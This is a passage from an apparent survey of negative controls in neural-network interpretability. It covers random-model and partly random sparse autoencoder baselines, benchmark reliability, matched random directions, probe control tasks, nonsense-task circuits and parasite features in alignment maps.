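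### Two readings of the result

Heap and colleagues regard the usual SAE metrics as useful but insufficient. Simpler structure in the text or architecture can produce the same high average score, so the score does not show that an SAE has found features the network learned to compute. They recommend random models as a routine comparison, but do not claim that SAEs on trained models find only this simpler structure.

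Heap and colleagues mention another interpretation, that the SAE may be correctly describing a simple computation the random network does perform, which is passing on its input. The "Stark" feature does respond to "Stark". On this view, the metric gave a high score to a true explanation, and the random network did have a computation to explain.

Both readings are compatible with the data, because they concern different claims. A random network can have features that are active on certain words, so it is not a negative control for the claim that a feature has this property. It is a negative control for the claim that the network learned to represent a concept, since a random network lacks that property by construction. Trained and random models of the larger sizes pass at similar rates, so for this second claim the ratio of positive to null acceptance is close to 1, and a high score is hardly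 evidence. The second claim is the relevant one for the many papers that use SAEs to find out what a network has learned.

The result may also be specific to language. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. They suggest that many useful concepts in language already have their own words, and that each word occurs rarely, which suits an SAE. The record of a chess game has no symbol for a concept such as a knight fork, so a network has to compute it.

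### Measures that do separate trained from random

Heap and colleagues found one measure that separated the trained models from the random ones, the entropy of the tokens on which a feature is active. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In the trained models entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise this way. High entropy alone does not indicate quality, since the noise control had high entropy throughout. The trained model differed in that some of its features had both high entropy and a good explanation.

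In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared the connections between features in trained and re-randomised models. They placed one SAE before an MLP layer and another after it, then measured how strongly each active input feature affected each active output feature. With 32 features active on each side, each token has 1,024 possible effects, and far fewer of these were large in the trained models. When they trained the SAEs to keep the number of large effects low, this number also fell more in the trained models than in the re-randomised ones. This training left the usual interpretability scores about the same, so the connections carry information that those scores don't capture.

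In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often SAEs that differ only in their random starting point learn the same features. In their main experiment, they trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations and called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs contained a close match. About 52% of features were stable, and 10% appeared in almost no other SAE. When they repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply, although written explanations of the features could still score highly.

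An unstable feature can still be meaningful. In a synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 true features in a shared two-dimensional space. The SAEs found the space but divided it differently each time, so features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The share of stable features also depends on the type of SAE, reaching 81% for one older design on the trained GPT-2. A figure such as 52% is therefore hard to interpret without the same figure for a random model analysed in the same way.

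*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compared the feature directions of SAEs trained with the same recipe on the small language model SmolLM2-135M and on a random copy of it. It measured leverage dispersion, which is how unevenly the directions contribute to covering the space of activations. Dispersion was close to the theoretical minimum on the random copy, and above that minimum at all ten layers tested on the trained model. The evidence comes from a single pair of models.

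A metric must at least distinguish trained models from random ones, but this doesn't establish that it measures whether an explanation is correct. Training changes many quantities, including the scale of the weights, and the metric could be responding to one of those instead. Randomising the model also doesn't test whether the SAE's own training matters, which *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* examines.

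### The case for formal null hypotheses

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats these results as examples of one problem. It lists cases where saliency maps, probes, SAEs, circuits and methods that match a network to an algorithm produced plausible explanations of random networks. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against a stated alternative.

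The paper separates false positives that are easy to remove from those that are harder. In a random BERT, it correlated many components of the activations with the sentiment of 300 film reviews. Some correlations passed the usual 5% threshold, as about one in twenty should by chance, but a standard correction for multiple tests removes them. No such correction will catch the harder cases, like the film-review probes described earlier, which did better than guessing but no better than probes on random copies of BERT.

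For these, the paper recommends comparing the real network with many random copies, as it did for the probes. If the real network were another random copy, the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less would be at most 5%, however many copies the researcher used.

Full randomisation is only one possible null hypothesis, and the paper recommends that researchers state which one they used. Randomising the layers but keeping the embeddings tests whether the information was already in the embeddings. Randomising one block tests whether the result depends on that block. Using a partly trained checkpoint can show whether the result requires full training. Rotating all the activations at a layer preserves the distances between them but removes any special role individual neurons had.

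The paper argues that such tests need not take much compute, since a rotation takes almost none and probes are quick to train. SAEs take more, because a full test would require training a new set for every random copy. Heap and colleagues repeated their experiments with several random seeds only on the smallest model. Their curves show that the scores were similar, but for the larger models they can't show how much the scores vary between random networks.

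The paper argues that many proposed improvements to methods, such as limiting the capacity of probes or adding random baselines, are already statistical remedies introduced case by case. This is its response to the possible objection that better methods will solve the problem without more statistics. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

It also calls beating a random network "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations of a trained network may all clear it. Its simplest example is a system with two pathways that works like an OR gate. A circuit containing only the first pathway and one containing only the second are equally faithful and equally small, so a researcher can't choose between them by preferring the simpler explanation. To tell them apart, the researcher has to intervene on individual components of the system itself.

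## Controls that randomise the explanation

A metric that distinguishes trained networks from random ones may still give a high score to almost any explanation of a trained network. To check for this, researchers keep the trained network and replace the explanation with a random one of the same form, such as a sparse autoencoder with random feature directions.

### Three partly random sparse autoencoders

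An SAE has two halves. The encoder determines when each feature is active and how strongly, and the decoder holds the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues fixed or restricted one half at random values and trained the rest. They compared three such baselines with fully trained SAEs:

- The Frozen Decoder keeps every direction at its random starting value. Training can change only when the features are active and how strongly.
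- The Soft-Frozen Decoder lets the directions move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, so 0.8 allows a turn of about 37 degrees.
- The Frozen Encoder ties each feature's activity to a fixed random direction. Training sets only the threshold above which the feature becomes active and the direction it adds.

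Korznikov and colleagues based the second baseline on an SAE that, in ordinary training, reached an explained variance of 0.80 in the first 5% of training (its final value was 0.86), while most of its directions had barely moved from their random starting points. They suspected that much of an SAE's score comes from small adjustments to random directions.

The main comparison used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features per SAE and about 160 active per token. The interpretability score, as in Heap et al., measures how well a language model can predict when a feature is active from a written description of it, and was computed on 200 features per SAE. Sparse probing picks the feature that best separates two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and trains a simple classifier on it. Causal editing copies some feature strengths from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo"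 to "Paris". After a good edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak.

On interpretability, the trained SAE scored 0.90. The abstract gives 0.87 for the baselines, and the results section gives 0.88 for the Soft-Frozen Decoder. The other scores, for an SAE type called BatchTopK, are averages over three random seeds:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
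|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different baselines. The Frozen Decoder does well on probing but poorly on editing, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder does the reverse. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on one-feature probing and editing. Most of the probing gaps are small, but they are usually statistically significant.

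The editing results are also weaker evidence outside layer 12. The editing score averages whether the intended attribute changed and whether the others stayed the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.52, trained or not. On Llama-3-8B, a baseline that had collapsed to an explained variance of zero still scored 0.485. The trained SAEs hardly succeeded at editing in those settings, so a baseline could match them without succeeding either.

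### How a partly random dictionary can score so well

A fully random SAE does much worse. David Chanin tested a smaller one on the same layer of Gemma in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. It scored 0.69 on interpretability, against 0.79 for the trained SAE, and 0.29 on editing, against 0.70. Much of the success of Korznikov and colleagues' baselines therefore probably comes from the half that they did train.

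Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when features are active, so Chanin could shuffle an SAE's directions without changing either score. The Frozen Decoder and Soft-Frozen Decoder restrict the directions but still train the encoder, which determines when features are active. The Frozen Encoder is therefore the more direct control for these two metrics. It did worse, scoring 0.64 on probing, and only about 30% of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7.

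The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. None of the SAE's directions can therefore point exactly along that feature. They can still point partly along it:

direction = 0.8 × random start + 0.6 × true feature

If the two parts are perpendicular, this direction has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the true feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the constraint leaves a lot of room for learning.

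Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowers the greatest possible similarity in this example to 0.31. With this limit, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, while probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. The stricter test supports the paper's argument better than the original does, because most of each score remained despite much less room to learn.

The size of the dictionary also helps, because probing selects the best of 73,728 features. Among that many random directions, the closest to a given concept has a similarity of about 0.09, over four times the typical value. The activation also contains information about the concept, and a random projection preserves some of it. Causal editing learns which features to copy, so it can combine many features even if none represents the attribute on its own.

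### What the result implies about SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues describe the baseline experiment as a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". A trained SAE could have found the network's real features and still score only slightly higher than a partly random one, if the metrics reward properties the two share.

Their synthetic experiment is more directly relevant to SAEs. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four types of SAE with the correct number of features and the correct average number active. They counted a feature as recovered if some SAE direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, three of the types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3 of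 the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active for every input, recovered 99.9%.

They then made some features far more common than others, as in real SAEs. All four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. In this dataset the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data without finding the rest.

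Recovery in such experiments depends heavily on the settings. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites a synthetic test in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the SAE kept 50 features active instead of 20. TopK's advantage also did not carry over to Gemma, where partly random versions of TopK were again competitive.

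Counting matched directions can overstate how much an SAE has recovered, because an SAE feature can match a true feature's direction without activating when the true feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy model and examined the features that matched a true direction with a similarity of at least 0.90. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of 22 such features were never active when the true feature was present, compared with 17 of 22 in a degraded SAE.

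### Later evidence for and against

Later papers have mostly responded by running similar comparisons on their own results. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAE features to check language models' predictions about clinical trials, compared trained features with an equal number of random directions, 162 of each for one task and 107 for another. The trained features scored higher on every measure of interpretability. But about half of the random directions were active on any given token, while SAE features are rarely active. Part of the trained features' advantage may come from sparsity, since a feature that responds to half of all tokens is hard to describe.

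*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect the changes that supervised fine-tuning makes to a model's activations. As a control, the authors replaced the SAE with random directions, keeping the same number of features (32,768) and the same sparsity (about 50 active per token). The random version detected the changes just as clearly, so they concluded that the detection was not evidence about the SAE's features. They tested only one set of random directions, so another set might do worse.

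The strongest evidence that SAE training does more than adjust random directions comes from repeated runs. Directions that stayed close to independent random starting points would rarely match between runs. Yet *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches between two runs for 92% of directions in SAEs with 512 features and 55% in SAEs with 32,768. Gerasimov and colleagues also found stable features in GPT-2. This evidence applies to the features that recur, and, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, it doesn't establish what those features mean.

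Better metrics may also help. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used photographs with labelled concepts to compare trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. The paper's two proposed measures, MATCHScore and TAPAScore, dropped clearly for both controls. Two existing measures barely changed, and the untrained SAE scored better than the trained ones on a third. So metrics can avoid the failure that Korznikov and colleagues found, although an untrained SAE is an easier control to reject than a half-trained one.

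### Which benchmark scores discriminate

Chanin asked more broadly whether scores on SAEBench, the standard set of SAE benchmarks, can distinguish better SAEs from worse ones. He audited six benchmarks: interpretability, causal editing, sparse probing, sae-probes, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and spurious correlation removal (SCR). The sae-probes benchmark is a version of probing with 113 datasets instead of 5. TPP removes the features most closely tied to one class, such as a profession, and checks that classifiers for other classes still work. SCR removes features tied to a misleading cue, such as gender, from a classifier meant to predict something else.

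Chanin first ran each benchmark five times on the same SAE, so any variation in the scores had to come from the benchmark. From this variation he calculated how far apart the scores of two single runs must be for the difference to be reliable. This threshold was below 0.01 for sae-probes and 0.035 for one-feature sparse probing. On Gemma, the best baseline and the trained SAE were only 0.03 apart on one-feature sparse probing, so a single run could not have reliably detected that difference. On one setting of TPP the threshold was 0.083, while the average score was only 0.094.

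He then trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations with 16,384 known features and checked whether each score rose with the quality of the SAE. Sparse probing did well. With 16 features, its rank correlation with true recovery was between 0.49 and 0.87 on tasks involving features the SAE had room to learn. On tasks built from features it had no room to learn, which served as a negative control, the correlation was between −0.22 and 0.19. TPP's correlation was about zero at its standard setting. SCR's was 0.65 at its standard setting but −0.64 when the test removed 500 features. Even at the standard setting, SCR ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. He could not test the interpretability and editing scores this way because they require real language.

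Finally, he tracked scores as SAEs trained on Gemma, and found that TPP and SCR fell at their largest settings. Among four closely related SAE designs, each trained three times, only 7 of 34 scores varied more between designs than chance would explain. Of those seven scores, four measured reconstruction, two came from sae-probes, and one came from causal editing.

Chanin recommends avoiding TPP and SCR and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six benchmarks. But shuffling an SAE's directions left scores on three of the benchmarks unchanged, including sae-probes, so a researcher who wants to edit a model with an SAE needs a different test. Shuffling did lower the TPP score, but only from 0.046 (standard deviation 0.029) to 0.004.

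### Matching a random direction to a real one

Suppose adding a feature's direction d to an activation changes the model's answer, and a researcher wants to know whether the concept behind d is responsible. The obvious control is a random direction r, but r may differ from d in its size, in how often it is active, in how much activations vary along it, and in how the researcher chose it. If adding r doesn't change the answer, any of these differences could be the reason, rather than the concept.

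To make a random control edit r, the researcher draws each coordinate from a normal distribution, then rescales r to the norm, or length, of the real edit. Matching the lengths rules out size as the explanation for any difference between their effects. Without this step, a real edit of length 10 would usually have a larger effect than a control of length 1, whatever the real edit represents.

*From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026) shows how much a result can depend on matching the size of the control perturbation. The study removed alpha waves, a brain rhythm, from recordings fed to a neural network and compared the effect on SAE features with that of a sham filter. The alpha filter had 7.33 times the effect on average, but only 1.42 times after the researchers matched how much the two filters distorted the recording. Dividing by the energy removed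 instead gave a ratio of 0.28, which reverses the conclusion, so a report should state which measure of size it matched.

Sometimes an effect survives this control. The LessWrong post *sae reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* compared SAE reconstructions with random changes to the original activation with the same error size or cosine similarity. The reconstructions disturbed the model's next-token predictions much more than the random changes did, so the size of the error could not explain the damage.

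An edit can also include this error by accident. Replacing an activation with an edited reconstruction adds the reconstruction error to the effect of the feature. To keep them apart, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend changing only the feature's contribution:

new activation = old activation + (new strength − old strength) × d

The control edit then needs to match only the length of the last term.

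How often a feature is active matters when the test ablates or describes features. A feature active on 2% of tokens can affect ten times as many predictions as one active on 0.2%, so it may look more important than a control that is rarely active. To match a feature active on 0.2% of tokens, the researcher measures the activation along the control's direction r over a large sample of text and sets the threshold at the 99.8th percentile. Chanin used one threshold for all his random features, which matched the average number active per token but not the frequency of each feature.

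Real features of similar frequency can also serve as controls. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) used them when comparing one quarter of an SAE's features with the rest. Before matching, the groups' frequencies differed by 0.72 standard deviations, and the first group's accuracy was 1.59 percentage points lower. Matching features to within ten percentile points cut the frequency difference to 0.08 standard deviations but left 30% of the first group unmatched. The accuracy gap was then 2.07 points, so frequency did not explain it, although the two estimates are too uncertain to show that matching made the gap larger.

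Matching the covariance of the activations rules out the explanation that any high-variance direction would work. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions, ten with a variance of 100 and the rest with a variance of 1. Along a direction chosen uniformly at random, the activations have an average variance of about 2, so almost any real feature will beat this control. Drawing the random direction r from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, then rescaling it, raises that average to about 50 and makes the control much stricter.

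In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, covariance-matched directions raised the Frozen Decoder's explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57 but lowered the Frozen Encoder's from 0.48 to 0.11. They used whichever directions worked better for each baseline, which avoids making trained SAEs look good by comparison with a weak baseline. A covariance-matched direction may also pick up some of the concept itself, in which case it is no longer a true negative control.

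None of these steps corrects for how the researcher found d, which may have been the best of 73,728 features at separating French text from English. A researcher can correct for this, as in Eftekharizadeh's experiment, by shuffling the labels, repeating the whole search and using the direction it returns as the control. This tests whether the search could have produced the result from any labels.

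Shuffling should preserve the structure of the labels. *Prediction is not Explanation* (2025) tried to predict the properties people associate with words from BERT's activations. One control replaced the table of properties with random numbers. Another gave each word as many random properties as it originally had. Neither table contained meaningful properties, yet predictions scored significantly higher on the second. A researcher who used only the first control would have mistaken the effect of the table's layout for knowledge in BERT.

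## Controls that use a false task or hypothesis

Many explanations come from a search. Researchers train a probe, prune a network to a circuit or look for the best direction in its activations, and keep whatever scores highest. A powerful enough search can find a high-scoring explanation whether or not the network works that way. Researchers can check for this by running the same search on a false target, such as meaningless labels, a task the network does not perform or an algorithm it does not follow. If the search succeeds there too, its success on the real target is weak evidence for the explanation it found.

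### Control tasks for probes

Hewitt and Liang developed this control for ELMo in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). ELMo is an early language model that represents each word as a vector that depends on the sentence around it. Probes could read a word's part of speech from these vectors with about 97% accuracy. This could be because ELMo represents parts of speech, or because the probes recognised each word and had memorised its usual part of speech. Memorising could work well because most words have the same part of speech in most sentences.

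Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can memorise by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, drawn with roughly the same frequencies as the 45 real tags. If "walk" was tagged as a preposition, it was a preposition in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. If each occurrence of "walk" had its own random tag instead, no probe could predict the tags in new text, and accuracy on the real tags would too easily exceed accuracy on the control.

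They defined a probe's selectivity as the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the large MLP can learn arbitrary tags nearly as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Cutting it to 10 hidden units lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points and made it much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did not make this MLP more selective.

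Selectivity can also change the result of a comparison with an untrained network. A linear probe for parts of speech had an accuracy of 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word vectors as input. Accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech, but selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising words, while the probe on the second layer had to use something ELMo had learned.

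Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need controls but consider this control task too simple. A lookup table can solve it by storing the tag of every training word and guessing the most common tag for any new word. If 3% of the test words are new and the guess is wrong for 85% of those, the table scores 1 − 0.03 × 0.85, or about 97%, without learning any parameters. The control task also removes ambiguity, because it always gives "walk" the same tag even though the real word can be a noun or a verb. Selectivity therefore corrects for memorising words, but not for a probe's ability to learn a task that depends on context.

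Another objection is that success on the control task depends on the network being probed as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the probe read from a random model. In Hewitt and Liang's own results, the linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags at ELMo's first layer and 65.2% at its second. Selectivity thus depends partly on how easily a probe can recognise words from the activations, which makes it more useful for comparing probes on one layer than for comparing layers. It remains a standard check, and Barez and colleagues recommend it in their 2026 survey.

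### A circuit for a nonsense task

Circuit searches have far more candidates. A network with 1,000 nodes contains about 2.6 × 10²³ different sets of 10 nodes. If only one set in 10²⁰ could perform some arbitrary task, about 2,600 sets could still perform it.

In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights are zero, hoping their circuits would be easier to understand. To find the circuits, they used a pruning algorithm that looks for the fewest nodes that still perform a narrow task well. The circuits were smaller than those in ordinary transformers and looked interpretable. A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program largely replicated the result, then tested whether the circuits matched what the models were doing.

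One of the tasks was to continue phrases such as "when Rita left," with "she" or "he", depending on the name. For the control, the researcher changed the right answers to "is" after male names and "when" after female names. There was no reason to expect the model to have learned this rule. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed the rule with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to an accuracy above 95%. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

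The researcher found the difference in size somewhat reassuring, and the control partly succeeded, because circuit size distinguished the real task from the nonsense one at the same loss. Allowing 30 nodes instead of 10 also makes the search much more powerful, since a 1,000-node network has about 10³⁴ times as many 30-node sets as 10-node sets. A 10-node circuit is therefore better evidence than a 30-node circuit with the same loss.

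But someone who found a 30-node circuit for a real task and checked only its loss would have had no warning. A fixed size limit would not solve this, because harder tasks may need more nodes and the number needed also depends on the ablation method. The researcher used zero ablation, which sets the removed nodes to zero. With mean ablation, the real pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes, more than the nonsense task needed with zero ablation. Each real task therefore needs its own nonsense version, preferably several, tested with the same ablation method.

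The nonsense task was also only partly false. The model does distinguish male names from female ones, and a circuit can use this distinction, but the model doesn't link it to "is" and "when". The control therefore tests whether the search can create a link between an input and an output, but not whether it can create the distinction itself.

### Problems in the circuits for real tasks

The circuits for the real tasks had faults too, despite their small size. In the full model, one attention head attends from the last word to the name. The pronoun circuit contained none of the nodes that direct this head's attention, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the nodes the head read from were strongly active on names and barely active elsewhere. It therefore got the right answer without an important step in the full model's computation.

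Some nodes also played different roles in the pruned circuit and the full model. In a task about whether a sentence ends with a question mark, one node detected questions in the circuit but not in the full model. In another task, a node responded to female names in the circuit but to male names in the full model. Such nodes can make a circuit seem easy to interpret when that interpretation is wrong for the full model.

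The researcher then tested whether circuits generalise as the full model does. The task was to complete phrases such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", matching the first name. During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that did *not* match the second name. When both people have the same gender, this shortcut gives the wrong pronoun. The full model still chose correctly on 81% of same-gender phrases, compared with 89% of opposite-gender ones.

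Of 100 pruning runs with different random starting points, 77 reached the required loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when both people had the same gender, so they implemented the wrong rule. Repeating the search and testing the circuits on new kinds of prompts exposed this error, which could not be detected from the loss on the pruning data.

Part of the problem came from layer normalisation, which rescales a transformer's activations to a standard size. Suppose the final activation has size 100, and 20 nodes each add 1 towards the right word. After rescaling, their combined contribution is 20/100 = 0.20. If pruning keeps only two of these nodes but shrinks the whole activation to size 5, their contribution is 2/5 = 0.40. The two nodes now appear to contribute more than all 20 did, because pruning removed most of the rest of the activation.

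The researcher closed this loophole by recording the scaling factors in the full model and reusing them in the pruned one. In the example, the two nodes would contribute only 2/100 = 0.02. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. These circuits generalised better to same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so the loophole was not the only problem. The researcher had also tuned the pruning settings only once for each model and task, so an unlucky choice could have affected all 100 runs.

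Pruning can also select nodes whose deletions have side effects that cancel out. One reader of the work suggested ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of nodes, so that a circuit cannot depend on one convenient combination.

Another reader questioned how much the nonsense results prove. The researcher had cited earlier studies in which pruning alone made networks with random weights perform well on image tasks. The reader replied that anyone who searches enough random pieces of metal will find a usable screw, but people can still learn what a real screw is for by looking at it. The reader also thought the studies merely illustrated the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that random networks contain small subnetworks that can be trained to full accuracy, but withdrew this point after learning that the studies had not trained the subnetworks' weights.

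The screw analogy is partly right, because training can put a circuit in one network even if a random network contains a similar one by chance. But finding a screw is evidence of design only if random pieces of metal rarely yield one. A pruning algorithm has so many candidates to choose from that usable circuits may be common, and the nonsense task is a way to find out how common.

### Alignment maps that fit almost any algorithm

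Some searches try to match a network to a whole algorithm. In causal abstraction, an algorithm describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. For the indirect-object task, the algorithm might have one variable that records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. In "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the order is ABBA and the answer is "Juana". If a researcher copies in the variable's value from a prompt with the order ABAB, the answer should change to "Kristi".

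The variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers train an alignment map that rewrites a layer's activation in new coordinates, some of which represent the variable. They copy those coordinates from one prompt's run into another's, convert the result back into an ordinary activation and run the rest of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

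Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm can be matched perfectly to almost any network. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable and that different inputs produce different activations. It also assumes that every layer has activations leading to each possible answer, that the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps, and that the network solves the task.

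Under these assumptions, each activation identifies its input, so an unrestricted map can give every input whatever coordinates suit the algorithm. A swap then creates a combination of coordinates that may never occur naturally, and the map can convert it into any activation that makes the network give the required answer. In effect, the map carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to turn the final activation into an answer.

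The theorem does not cover untrained networks, since they do not solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues tested them experimentally, using reversible neural networks as flexible maps. On a small task of judging whether pairs of inputs match, these maps reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. On the indirect-object task, they reached 100% on randomly initialised Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The maps could also align the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

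The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map had near-perfect accuracy before training began and throughout it. Linear maps had near-perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy followed the model's own performance more closely.

In practice, the flexible maps did not fit one algorithm for the matching task, where accuracy stayed at about 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues' further tests suggested that the activations contained the information but the map was too small to use it. A failed search can therefore reflect a limit of the search rather than of the network. The maps for the indirect-object task also did badly when the test prompts used names absent from the training prompts, because the maps had partly memorised the training names. Accuracy on familiar names had not revealed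 this.

### Restricting the map

The obvious response is to restrict the map, for example by requiring it to be linear. A linear map cannot assign coordinates to each input individually, so a match found with one is more informative about the network. Sutter and colleagues agree that their theorem does not apply to linear maps, and they advise using linear maps where there is reason to think the network represents the relevant features linearly. But some networks represent features non-linearly, and a linear map could miss these. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow, a problem that had already come up in the debate over simple and complex probes.

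In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem and are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even if the map between them is very contrived. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation, because an explanation should help predict what the network will do in new situations. For example, suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and can compare those judgements. If the child uses a general notion of sameness, the same method should work for arrows pointing up or down. A map fitted only to the familiar examples gives no reason to expect the method to work for arrows.

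On this view, the right restriction depends on the kind of system and the purpose of the explanation. Geiger and colleagues think linear maps may often be suitable, and cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict how a model behaves on altered versions of a task. The view also explains that the failure on new names matters because the map supported the algorithm on familiar names but could not be used to predict what would happen with others.

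A false task can still pass when the map is restricted. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a rule in which the subject's gender decides whether the verb is singular or plural, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". English has no such rule, so a competent language model should not follow it. They searched for the rule in Pythia-1B with a map that rotates the activation and then applies a small linear transformation to two of its coordinates. Swapping one of these coordinates between sentences strongly shifted the model's verb prediction toward the form the false rule requires.

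A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose the network has a coordinate g, which is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman and has no effect on the verb. A second coordinate, n, determines the verb, which is plural if n is positive. Every subject is singular, so n is always −1. A linear map can replace the pair (g, n) with (g, n − g):

1. For "the man", g = −1 and n = −1, so n − g = 0.
2. The researcher copies g = +1 from "the woman" and leaves n − g at 0.
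3. Converting back gives n = 0 + 1 = 1, and the verb becomes plural.

The map, not the network, connected gender with the verb, by defining its second coordinate as a mixture of the two. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They proved that linear maps can create such features whenever inputs separate cleanly enough along one direction and another direction controls the output. They proved a similar result for pure rotations under stricter conditions, although rotations had a weaker effect in the experiment.

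The gender rule is implausible, but the same problem can affect plausible hypotheses. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and a language model might do the same. Pure rotations had failed to locate a carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but the slightly more flexible map found a coordinate that changed the tens digit as predicted. To check whether the model used this coordinate, the researchers removed the two dimensions the map had found. Addition accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions.

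The dimensions were therefore sufficient to control the answer but hardly necessary for producing it. The paper acknowledges that other parts of the model might have compensated for the removal. The model might also represent the carry in a non-linear way that the search missed. The result therefore counts only against this particular coordinate and leaves open whether the model carries.

The paper also offers a way to recognise parasite features by moving activations across the two dimensions and recording how the output changes. For real subject-verb number agreement, each sentence's activations already lay in the region that produced its own verb form. In the two parasitic cases, one direction separated the inputs and a perpendicular one controlled the output.

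### A false hypothesis that passes causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis without training a map. The hypothesis states what information each part of a network uses. The test then replaces activations with activations from other inputs that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is true. If it claims that a part only checks whether a number is above 3, for instance, the value for 5 can be replaced with the value for 8. A true hypothesis implies that such replacements leave average performance unchanged. Researchers often report the result as

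loss recovered = (random loss − loss after replacement) / (random loss − original loss)

where the random loss comes from shuffling the correct answers. A score of 100% means that average performance has not changed.

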